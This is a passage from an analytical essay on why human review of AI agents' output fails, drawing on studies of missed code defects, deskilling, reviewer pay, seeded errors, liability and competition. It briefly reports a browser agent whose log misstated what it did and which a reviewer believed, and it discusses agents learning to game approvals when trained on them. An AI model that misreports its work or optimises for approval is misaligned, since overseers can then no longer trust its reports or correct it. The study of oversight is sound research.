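*Looks Fine to Me*, whose interviews showed people adjusting their oversight to the stakes, also reports an experiment that examines where review broke down. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but violated a requirement. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

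Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The other 43 got through for different reasons:

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

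In 34 of the 43 cases, then, the participant never had the decisive evidence. Only five cases resemble automation bias in the narrow sense, and some of those may have been ordinary misunderstandings. Most participants did something beyond the supplied checks, but steps such as asking the agent to "check" its own code wouldn't necessarily reveal a missing refund.

This sounds like inattention, and it may have been rational, since one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve more effort. But someone who knowingly skips a check should also know that the code might be wrong, yet participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. They saw their results after the first three tasks, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, and they still missed about half of the defects in the second round. Their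 ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. They seem to have had some idea of how much they had checked, but not of how little those checks showed about whether the code was correct.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one case the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order when it had added only two, and the participant read the log and believed it. In a later study, participants who approved wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had been reasonable. A sensible plan is some evidence that the answer is correct, but little evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

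For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly improved (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are very rough because the study had 12 participants. A rationally inattentive reviewer might also use a better display to save time instead of catching more errors. But greater confidence would make sense only if the display had made participants' approvals more reliable, and there was little sign of that.

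### Lost skill and training on approvals

These experiments last hours, but two slower processes could make review worse over months or years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one in 1983 as an irony of automation: a machine that does most of the work takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to people who oversee AI agents and argues that overseeing weakens the abilities it depends on.

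It is a position paper with no data of its own, but some evidence supports each step of its argument. Skill seems to matter for catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. On the loss of skill, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

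A developer who loses skill has to work harder to learn the same amount about a command, which raises κ and can lead the developer to stop reviewing commands altogether. Each decision to skip reviewing a command may be reasonable by itself, because one more reading would add almost nothing to the developer's skill. The loss becomes visible only after thousands of such decisions, and the employer or the next team may bear it.

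The other slow process runs through the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if companies treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, careless approvals teach the agents to produce whatever gets approved. Suppose an agent earns one point for each approval and nothing for a rejection. A good output earns 1 − f on average and a bad one earns 1 − h, so the reward for being good is

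(1 − f) − (1 − h) = h − f.

This is the reviewer's responsiveness. Suppose a confident summary raises the approval rate by five percentage points, whatever the quality of the work. If responsiveness is 0.80, turning a bad output into a good one is worth 16 times as much to the agent as adding the summary, but if it is 0.03, the summary is worth more. When review is nominal, approvals contain no information about quality, so training on them can only reward other things.

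Nobody has yet shown that this loop operates in a deployed coding agent. Companies could weaken it by training agents on automated tests or on another model's judgements. Training on approvals might be safe enough if somebody regularly compared a sample of them with a careful independent review.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Since both accounts predict less checking of reliable systems, telling them apart takes other evidence. Three changes to the reviewer's situation are informative.

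| Change | Rational inattention | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes rise | The reviewer examines outputs more closely | The reviewer still gives the machine's answer too much weight |
| The reviewer learns the true error rate | Reading and verdicts adjust to it | The excess weight remains |
| Decisive evidence becomes effortless to see | The catch rate rises sharply | The catch rate changes little |

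Higher stakes can change a biased reviewer's verdict too. The developer who counted the note twice put the probability of a bad command at 0.003. If the loss from approving a bad command rose from 100 to 1,000, the developer would reject any command with a probability above 0.001, including this one. Checking whether people open more files or give more accurate risk estimates when more is at stake is therefore a better test than checking whether they reject more.

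Telling reviewers the error rate distinguishes a wrong belief from a bias. Some developers who approve everything overestimate the agent, and they should start reading the commands once they know the true rate. If they learn that 1 in 100 commands is bad and still act as if it were 1 in 2,000, a mistaken belief about the error rate can't be the reason.

*Looks Fine to Me* offers limited evidence on how people learn such rates for themselves. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success is weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so a reviewer estimating the error rate sensibly would not relax that fast. The pattern better fits the attentional model, in which a failure briefly draws attention back. But the group with a task in between had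 only six people, and the order of tasks may have affected the results.

The prediction about free evidence is the sharpest in principle, but it is hard to test because evidence that is effortless to open may still take effort to understand. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A person reading such a record would have that evidence available, but in some cases among hundreds of other lines, so missing it could still be inattention rather than automation bias.

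### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This practice also leaves a record of what the reviewer thinks without the AI.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the AI's answer and one that showed the answer only on request. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations of the advice. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction might therefore drop the most effective ones.

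People who judge before seeing the AI's answer also need to know how to combine it with their own. A developer might read the note in the project files, write down "safe" and then see the agent agree. If the agent relied on the same note, the developer may still count it twice.

When the answers differ, the developer may well be the one who is wrong. If a developer would pick the wrong cloud role 5% of the time and the agent 0.1% of the time, about 98% of their disagreements would come from the developer's mistakes. After enough of these, the developer might reasonably start deferring to the agent again, and would then also defer when the administrative role came up.

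The time this takes depends on what the reviewer has to write down. At 30 seconds per prompt, recording a judgment first would take almost 17 hours for the 2,000 prompts in the first example, but only 50 minutes if the program required it just for the 100 prompts that change somebody's access. If the developer wrote "read-only, billing data" before seeing the agent's command, it would be hard to overlook that the command grants full administrative control. For a 500-line change to a program, the developer could write down a few requirements to test, such as what should happen to a refund, but writing an independent version of the whole change would mean redoing the agent's work.

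## What reviewers are paid and blamed for

A reviewer who records a judgement first still has to put effort into forming it. In the running example, the developer had a good reason to do so, because the developer bore the loss, L, from a bad command. But many reviewers are employees. If an employee approves the administrative role, the employer pays for the repairs and its customers may lose their data, while the employee may suffer little more than embarrassment.

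Suppose an employed developer bears all of the delay from rejecting a good command but only a tenth of the loss from approving a bad one. With r = 1 and κ = 25 as before, the employee's L falls from 100 to 10, and the always-approve threshold rises from 0.073% to 7.4%. At an error rate of 1%, the employee therefore approves every command unread, while a developer who bore the whole loss would catch 94% of bad commands.

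### The contracting paradox

An employer could try to close this gap with a bonus for correct work. Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that the bonus has to grow as the AI improves, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, a person corrects an AI's outputs, and the employer sees whether the final results are right but not how hard the person worked.

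Suppose that reading an output takes effort worth c to the reviewer, catches a share h of the AI's errors and spoils no good outputs. The employer pays a bonus R for every output that ends up correct. A reviewer who reads nothing passes on the AI's work and collects the bonus with probability 1 − ε. Reading raises this probability by εh, so it is worth the effort only if

R ≥ c/(εh).

If a review costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors, a bonus for correct outputs has to be $25 to cover that effort at an error rate of 5%, and $250 at 0.5%. The employer pays it on almost every item, since 99% of outputs are correct after review in the first case and 99.9% in the second. Nearly all of that money rewards the AI's accuracy. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who never checks still collects $248.75 per item on average, the same as a careful reviewer earns after subtracting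 the $1 of effort.

In economics, a rent is pay above what the effort is worth. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same effect in investment projects that people and AI carry out together. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the worker's rent goes up.

Whether the employer should pay such a bonus depends on the loss from an error. The table shows the employer's total cost per item, including losses from uncaught errors at an assumed $1,000 each.

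| Error rate | Bonus per correct output | Cost with the bonus | Cost with no review | Cost if the employer could buy each reading for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $16 | $31 | $80 | $17 |
| 4% | $31 | $39 | $40 | $9 |
| 3% | $42 | $47 | $30 | $7 |
| 0.5% | $250 | $251 | $5 | $2 |

Reading an output is worth a dollar of effort when the error rate is above 0.125%, but the bonus is worth paying only above about 3.9%. Between these rates, the employer forgoes a review that would be worth more than the effort it takes. The employer would also prefer an AI that errs 8% of the time to one that errs 4% of the time, because keeping the reviewer reading is less expensive with the worse AI. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, likewise says that a rational manager might prefer a less reliable AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures,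 or delay adopting the AI. In this example, though, the employer prefers a worse AI only within a narrow range of error rates. An AI with a 3% error rate and no reviewer already costs less than either the 4% or the 8% AI.

### Fines, visible effort and larger batches

The paradox depends on two assumptions. One is that the employer can't observe effort. If it could, it would pay a dollar or slightly more for each reading whatever the error rate, as in the last column of the table.

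The other is that pay can't be negative. Suppose the employer could instead pay a flat $1.25 per item and fine the reviewer $250 for every error that gets through. At an error rate of 0.5%, a careful reviewer would lose an average of 25 cents per item and keep $1, which covers the effort. A careless one would lose the whole $1.25. The employer's net cost would be $1 per item instead of almost $250. The fine still has to grow as errors become rarer, but a careful reviewer also pays it less often, so the average cost stays the same.

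Real employers can't impose very large fines. At an error rate of 0.05%, the fine would be $2,500, or the pay for 2,000 items, and even a careful reviewer would sometimes have to pay it. Dismissal is a more common penalty, but it only deters people whose job pays more than they could earn elsewhere, so employers who rely on it must again pay part of the rent.

Many people review carefully because they want to do good work, but if they care about catching errors, the same arithmetic applies. A reviewer who gets satisfaction worth $50 from each error caught will read when the AI's error rate is 5%, where reading brings $2 of satisfaction on average, but not when it is 0.5%, where reading brings 20 cents. Pride in being thorough would still motivate reviewers if the AI improved, because it doesn't depend on finding errors.

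Another option is to reward a whole batch of work. Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers don't mind risk, average pay under any rule based only on the correctness of the results must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε. At that minimum, a tenfold drop in errors would add a fixed amount to the pay instead of multiplying it by ten. However, their proof assumes that a single rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by designing a rule for it.

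Suppose, for example, that the error rate is 0.5% and the employer pays about $443 for a batch of 200 outputs if all of them are correct, and nothing otherwise. A careful reviewer earns this 82% of the time and a careless one 37% of the time. Careful reading therefore raises expected pay by $200, enough to cover the effort, while a careful reviewer's pay averages only about $1.80 per output. But this payment rule fits only one error rate. If the AI became ten times as reliable, reading the batch would raise expected pay by only $33, and the reviewer would stop reading. The employer would then need batches of about 2,000 outputs and a larger payment, which the reviewer could lose by missing a single error.

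Paying for accuracy also requires someone to find out which outputs were correct. Checking a random tenth and multiplying the bonus by ten gives the reviewer the same incentive for the same average pay, so spot checks reduce the amount of checking but don't remove the paradox. Comparing two reviewers doesn't remove it either, because two people who approve everything always agree.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study annotators who say which of two AI answers they prefer, a task with no single right answer. They propose monitoring the annotators' consistency instead of comparing them with experts, and show that a simple bonus comes close to the ideal payment scheme once the employer monitors enough samples. But they assume that careless annotators pick answers at random and are therefore inconsistent, so their monitoring would miss a careless reviewer who consistently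 approves everything.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose to pay for something a careless reviewer can't get from the AI. A seeded error is a known bad output that the employer places in the review stream. (It can also measure the catch rate, but here its purpose is to raise it.) Suppose a share ρ of the items are seeded, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each seed corrected and nothing extra for ordinary items. Reading is worth the effort if

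ρhb ≥ c.

The AI's error rate, ε, does not appear in this condition. With 5% of items seeded, a bonus of $25 is enough. The reviewer catches 80% of the seeds, so the employer pays the bonus on 4% of items, or $1 per item on average. That cost is the same whether the AI errs once in twenty outputs or once in a million. A reviewer who reads nothing lets every seed through and earns no bonus, so the bonus leaves the reviewer no rent.

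Labelling companies have long used "gold" questions, whose answers they already know. Yin and colleagues count bonuses for ordinary gold questions among the schemes that collapse. A reviewer can copy the AI's answer and still collect the bonus if that answer is right, so the scheme works only on gold questions that the AI gets wrong.

Preparing seeds also costs money. At $5 per seed, seeding 5% of items adds 25 cents per item. With an error rate of 0.5%, the employer in the table would then pay about $2.25 per item, including the cost of errors that still get through, compared with $5 without review. The employer could save on preparation by seeding only 1% of items and raising the bonus to $125, but the reviewer's income would then depend more on luck.

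A developer at a permission prompt approves or rejects commands instead of correcting them, which creates a problem that doesn't arise in Yin and colleagues' setting. A reviewer who rejects every command catches every seeded one and earns $1.25 per item without reading anything, while a careful reader earns $1, which only just makes up for the effort. The employer therefore also has to discourage false rejections, and deducting a little more than $1.32 from the reviewer's bonuses for each good command rejected would be enough here. Alternatively, the employer could pay only if the reviewer explains what is wrong with the seeded command. The program must also block any seeded command the reviewer approves, because otherwise the test itself could grant an administrative role.

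The scheme fails if reviewers can easily recognise the seeds, since they could then work on those and skip the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's outputs in ways that resemble its natural mistakes, or reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as seeds, but they include only errors that somebody noticed, so training on them may make reviewers very good at catching the kinds of error that people already catch.

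Yin and colleagues also argue that seeds don't have to be perfectly realistic when finding an error takes much more effort than fixing it. A proofreader has to read the page to find a planted mistake, and would probably see the real ones on the way. The argument is less convincing for an agent's commands, because a reviewer looking for misspelled file names can find all of them without checking what a cloud role permits.

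There is no direct evidence yet that reviewers respond to such payments as the theory predicts. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, and it reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money. But the reviewers were simulated, and they chose their effort by the formula the theory assumes.

### When a better AI makes a worker less valuable

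In the contracting paradox, the AI always produces the first draft. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who also decides whether to use the AI. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent verifying its output. If the worker detects an error, they redo the task themselves. The institution judges the worker by results and doesn't control either choice.

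For any given s, each task the worker delegates brings the same gain or loss, so it is best to delegate all of them or none. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything without checking it, or delegates everything and checks it. A tiny change in the AI or the worker can move the worker from one of these choices to another.

Huang and colleagues' illustrative parameters show how large the jump can be. A worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand. Getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also subtracts 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. Suppose doing a task by hand takes this worker an effort of 2, using the AI takes none, and the worker can't detect the AI's errors.

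If the AI is right 60% of the time, delegating would lose the worker 14 × 0.15 = 2.1 and save 2 in effort, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 61%, the loss falls to 1.96 and the worker delegates everything. The worker's value to the institution then drops from 6.9 to 3.9, and returns to its old level only when the AI is right about 73% of the time. The worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so neither automation bias nor a mistaken belief causes the drop.

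The ability to verify makes a big difference. When the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker who can't detect errors is worth 4.9, while a colleague who catches 59% of the errors is worth 8.6, more than either was worth without the AI. But getting better at verifying doesn't always help the institution. Suppose a faster worker needs an effort of only 1 to do a task by hand, and starts out working that way. If this worker gets slightly better at verifying, delegating and verifying can become easier than working by hand, while the worker still catches only about a third of the AI's errors. The worker's value then falls from 7.2 to 7.0.

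An institution could raise the reward for success to make workers do the task by hand, but this runs into the same difficulty as the bonus for reviewers. For the worker who can't detect errors, the figures are:

| AI's accuracy | Extra reward needed per success | Cost per task | Loss it prevents per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 65% | 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 26 | 19.5 | 0.7 |

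The extra reward grows quickly because it has to make up for the effort the worker saves by using the AI, while the accuracy gap between the two keeps shrinking.

These results depend on the institution seeing only outcomes. They would hold even if negative pay were allowed, since the worker already bears a loss from failure. Huang and colleagues find that if verification is observable, rewarding it directly shrinks the range in which AI lowers a worker's value. They also show that the jumps become smoother when each further bit of delegation is less convenient than the last. The sudden drop from 6.9 to 3.9 therefore comes partly from assuming that all tasks are alike, and a real workforce would probably change its habits more gradually.

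Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model people's skill or the AI's unreliability as depending on how people work, and find that more AI assistance can then lower productivity. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model workers who misjudge what the AI can do, and find that overestimating it widens the range in which the AI lowers a worker's value.

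Huang and colleagues show how real data could supply the model's parameters by applying it to a clinician who read 38 chest x-rays with and without an AI. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases without the AI and in 15 with it, and took about a third less time when using it. We would expect this pattern from someone who gives up accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

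### Experiments on effort and pay

Dell'Acqua's earlier paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people work less when their AI is better. In a field experiment with a recruitment firm, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés using algorithmic recommendations whose quality varied at random between recruiters. Those with better recommendations spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with worse recommendations.

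This supports the claim that people can perform worse when they work with a more accurate machine. It doesn't show that incentives were the reason, because Dell'Acqua varied the algorithm, not the pay. Complacency after a run of good recommendations would have led recruiters to behave in much the same way.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, did vary the pay. Their 180 participants classified 30 distorted images within five minutes and could either accept an AI's answer or solve each image themselves. In the model behind the experiment, a person accepts the AI's answer if

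P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of solving the image, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one has no penalty and solving an image takes effort worth 1p, a rational person accepts advice from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are.

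Each participant worked under one of three payment schemes, all with the same maximum of £1.80:

- The baseline paid 6p for any correct answer.
- The static bonus paid 3p for any correct answer and another 3p if the participant had solved the image independently.
- The dynamic bonus also paid 3p for any correct answer, and added 6p for independent solutions only on images where the AI had low confidence.

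The dynamic bonus reduced overreliance and improved the combined accuracy of people and AI. The static bonus rewarded participants for working alone even on images where the AI was better, and they pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

Holstein and colleagues could pay participants for independent work because they had to choose openly between accepting the AI's answer and solving the task themselves. A permission prompt doesn't record that choice, so the more useful lesson is probably that employers should pay for attention where the AI is likely to be wrong. Wharton's summary similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

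Suppose an AI errs 0.5% of the time, and 90% of its errors fall in a tenth of its outputs, which the employer can identify in advance. The error rate in that tenth is 4.5%, so by the bonus formula a bonus of $28 is enough there, or about $2.75 when averaged over all outputs. A general bonus would have cost about $250. With a loss of $1,000 per error, the employer's total cost is about $4.15 per item, slightly less than the $5 for no review. This only works if the AI's confidence, or some other sign, shows where the errors are.

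### Who pays for the harm

Courts and legislators can also change a reviewer's incentives by deciding who pays when an AI harms someone else. Liability works like the fine described above. Suppose an error costs a customer $1,000, and a user can catch 80% of errors by spending $1 per output on checking. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking prevents an average of $4 of harm per output. A user who has to compensate the customer will therefore check, and will stop only when errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile for society either.

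If the company that developed the AI pays instead, the user has only a reputation to protect, and checks only if each error would do at least $250 of damage to it. This is the same figure as the bonus in the contracting paradox. As the AI improves, both figures rise in the same way.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model this trade-off in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper. A user decides whether to carry out a risky activity, whether to ask an AI about it, and whether to check the AI's answer. Making the user liable gives the right incentives for all three decisions. Making the AI company liable distorts them, partly because the user can then pass on blame by using the AI. It can also make users too cautious. A user who expects to do little checking under this rule, and whose reputation would still suffer if something went wrong, may avoid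 the AI altogether.

The argument for making the AI company liable is that it gives the company a reason to invest in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues assume that users can't observe this investment, so they won't pay more for a product just because the company says it is accurate. They conclude that user liability is better only when getting users to check is critical, and that the AI company should be liable once the technology is good enough to use without checking. Before then, an improvement in the technology can do harm if it leads users to stop making checks that are still worthwhile. An AI company may also invest less in accuracy if its users are good at finding mistakes.

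*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) is more favourable to user liability. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, making them fully liable leads to both the right amount of effort and the right investment in accuracy, because users will pay more for an AI that exposes them to less liability. The two models therefore differ mainly in what buyers know. De Chiara and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for most AI products, since a customer can rarely measure an error rate of 0.5% before buying.

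Obidzinski and Oytana then assume that users overestimate the AI. In the example, suppose a user believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is 0.5%. Checking seems to prevent only 80 cents of harm, so the user doesn't check, even when fully liable. Making the AI company bear part of the loss can help, because the company can otherwise profit from the user's overestimate by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Under some conditions, it also leads users to put in more effort. The extra effort must come from the change in the AI's accuracy, because bearing a smaller share of the loss by itself gives users less reason to check.

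A court that could observe effort could use a simpler rule and make users pay only if they had failed to check. Obidzinski and Oytana rule out this kind of negligence rule because a user's mental effort is unobservable. De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule under which an AI company escapes liability if the user neglected to check, and find that it leaves even fewer cases where plain user liability is best. They acknowledge that the rule may require evidence that courts can't easily get. A log of approvals, for example, would not show whether the user had checked.

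User liability also depends on the user being able to pay, as fines do. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that both the user and the manufacturer can pay, and cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, which found that a manufacturer may need to cover what an insolvent user can't. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking saves a user with only $100 to lose an average of 40 cents, so it isn't worth a dollar of effort.

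The user that a court holds liable is often a company, while the person at the prompt is an employee. The company then has good reason to want careful review, but it still has to get the employee to do it, so the contracting paradox applies inside the company. A law that made the employee personally liable would face the problem of the $100 user, although it would let the company blame the employee.

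## When competition lowers review quality before it removes reviewers

A company liable for its AI's errors has to decide whether to have a reviewer and how many minutes the reviewer may spend on each output. Competition can affect both decisions. Cutting the minutes is less visible than dropping the reviewer, because a person's name is still on every approval.

### Minutes per output and the decision to keep a reviewer

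The following model is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result. As in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, reading reduces the remaining risk at a constant rate, so t minutes catch a bad output with probability

h = 1 − e^(−at),

where a measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Each minute adds less to the catch rate than the one before. To keep things simple, the reviewer never rejects a good output. Let c be what a minute of review costs the firm, including wages and any business it loses by being slower. If the firm bears the whole loss L from each bad output it approves, its average cost per output is

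εLe^(−at) + ct,

which is lowest at

t* = (1/a) ln(εLa/c).

Once c reaches εLa, even the first minute costs more than the errors it would prevent, and the best reading time is zero. (For a given c, reading stops when the error rate falls to c/(aL), the same threshold as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.)

In the table, a = 0.5, the error rate is 1% and each error causes a loss of $1,000. The value of a review is the loss it prevents minus the cost of the minutes it takes.

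| Cost of a minute | Minutes per output | Catch rate | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3.2 | 80% | $4.78 |
| $2.20 | 1.6 | 56% | $1.99 |
| $2.50 | 1.4 | 50% | $1.53 |
| $4 | 0.4 | 20% | $0.21 |
| $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The approval rate rises only from 99.2% to 100% over this range.

A reviewer also has a fixed cost, F, for things like training and the software that holds each output until somebody approves it. Suppose F is $2 per output. The presence benefit, B, is what the firm gains from having a reviewer, no matter how well that person reviews. The firm keeps the reviewer as long as the value of the review plus B is at least F.

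If B, the firm's gain from the reviewer's presence apart from the quality of the work, is zero, the firm drops the reviewer when a minute of review costs about $2.20. By then the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 56%, but the review is still substantive. If B is $3, the reviewer's presence alone more than covers the fixed cost, so the firm keeps the reviewer however expensive a minute becomes. At $5 a minute, the reviewer approves everything unread. Competition lowers review quality in both cases, but it turns review into a formality only when B is large enough.

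The catch rate at which the firm drops the reviewer satisfies

h + (1 − h) ln(1 − h) = (F − B)/(εL).

The share of errors a reviewer still catches when the firm drops the reviewer doesn't depend on how fast the reviewer reads. That share is 41% when B is $1 and 14% when B is $1.90.

Improving the AI has much the same effect as raising the cost of a minute of review. If the error rate halves to 0.5% while a minute still costs $1, the best review catches 60% of errors and is worth $1.17, which is less than the fixed cost. A firm with no presence benefit drops the reviewer. A firm with a presence benefit (B) of $3 keeps the reviewer, who stops reading once the error rate falls to 0.2%.

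A presence benefit can still do some good because, at costs between $2.20 and $5 a minute, it preserves a review that the firm would otherwise abandon. At $2.50, that review catches half of all errors. If the benefit instead depended on quality and equalled $3 times the catch rate, the firm would review more thoroughly, but it would drop the reviewer at $3.25 a minute, when the catch rate was still 50%. Nobody would approve outputs unread, but some outputs that would have had a quick review would get no review at all.

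The published models closest to this one each cover part of it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, firms check a task only if checking costs less than their verification budget, and they deploy AI agents on many other tasks without checking. The budget rises with the firm's liability and the number of agents, and falls as agents become better aligned with what people want. If nobody has to pay for failures, it shrinks to its minimum. The paper also argues that competitive markets underprice verification, but it only sketches this argument and leaves the full treatment for a later version. Its model has no presence benefit, so nobody signs the unchecked work.

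It does add a reason why checking might become more expensive. The cost of checking a task is inversely proportional to the checker's experience, and people gain experience by doing routine work. If agents take over half of that work and no simulated practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much. In the illustration, this would halve the value of a. At $1 a minute, the reviewer would then read for longer (3.7 minutes) but catch only 60% of errors.

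*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models only the removal of workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on rival firms. Suppose AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay. Each replacement then saves the firm 70% of a wage and costs the industry 35% of a wage in sales. A single firm that owned the whole industry would take all the lost sales into account. With two firms, each automates 1.5 times as much as would be best for both together, and with very many firms, twice as much as would be best for all of them. But the model assumes that AI and people do every task equally well, so it can't show whether review quality falls before reviewers are removed.

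### Rivalry over speed

The illustration so far takes the cost of a minute of review as given. Suppose two firms pay their reviewers $1 a minute and make $20 profit on each output. Customers can see how long they wait but not how carefully reviewers checked the work. A firm loses 7.5% of its customers, or $1.50 of profit per output, for every minute it is slower than its rival. A minute of review therefore costs each firm $2.50, and both choose to spend 1.4 minutes reviewing each output and catch half of the errors.

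If both firms spent 3.2 minutes instead, neither would lose customers, assuming that nobody stops buying from both. They would catch 80% of errors, and each would be $1.17 better off per output. But either firm could then gain customers by cutting its review time, so an agreement would be hard to keep, especially because neither can see how long the other's reviewers spend reading.

Models of races to build advanced AI have a similar structure, except that teams choose a level of safety instead of minutes of review. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one by Armstrong and colleagues in which more safety slows a team's progress, and less safety makes a disaster more likely if that team wins. Each team has a reason to cut safety, which gives the others a reason to do the same. The outcome also depends on "enmity", which is how much a team minds if another team wins.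 A team with no enmity values a rival's safe success as much as its own. Firms that compete for customers have close to the maximum enmity, since a rival's sale is worth nothing to them.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly, while the risk of an accident falls only on those who ignore safety, much as a firm might bear the whole loss from its own errors. Even then, speed can be worth the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game by Domingos and Han with similar payoffs. In each round, an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earns 1.0 or 0.6. The unsafe player also moves 1.5 steps forward instead of one, and whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize. The only drawback is that each unsafe choice adds to the player's own risk of a setback.

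Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. If firms behave the same way, those losing customers will cut review time first, and the leaders may then have to follow.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down together. In all of these models, firms choose how safe or how fast to be, and none of the models includes a reviewer who stays in place after the checking stops.

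Competition can also improve review. If customers noticed errors, and each error that got through cost the firm another $1,500 in future business, L would be $2,500 and the firm would go back to reading for 3.2 minutes even at $2.50 a minute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that such firms will do well, because once anyone can produce output at little cost, customers will pay for output that somebody has checked and is willing to insure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability and the advantages of a reliable system can change the result.

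*Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan, 2011) studies services that are worth more when the provider spends longer with each customer. In its model, more competing providers lead to higher prices and slower service, probably because each provider has a shorter queue, so a longer appointment delays fewer people. In the terms used here, competition lowers c.

This result depends on customers valuing the time they receive. A patient may notice that a doctor is in a hurry, but a software buyer doesn't see how long anyone spent reading the code. The result also depends on competition shortening the queue. If every firm's agents produce more output each year, reviewers may have more to read even when there are more firms.

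Reviewers can face pressure to work faster even in organizations that don't compete for customers, such as police forces. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* describes a conflict between productivity and oversight, which can create this pressure if police budgets already count on the time that AI is supposed to free up.

### Where the presence benefit comes from

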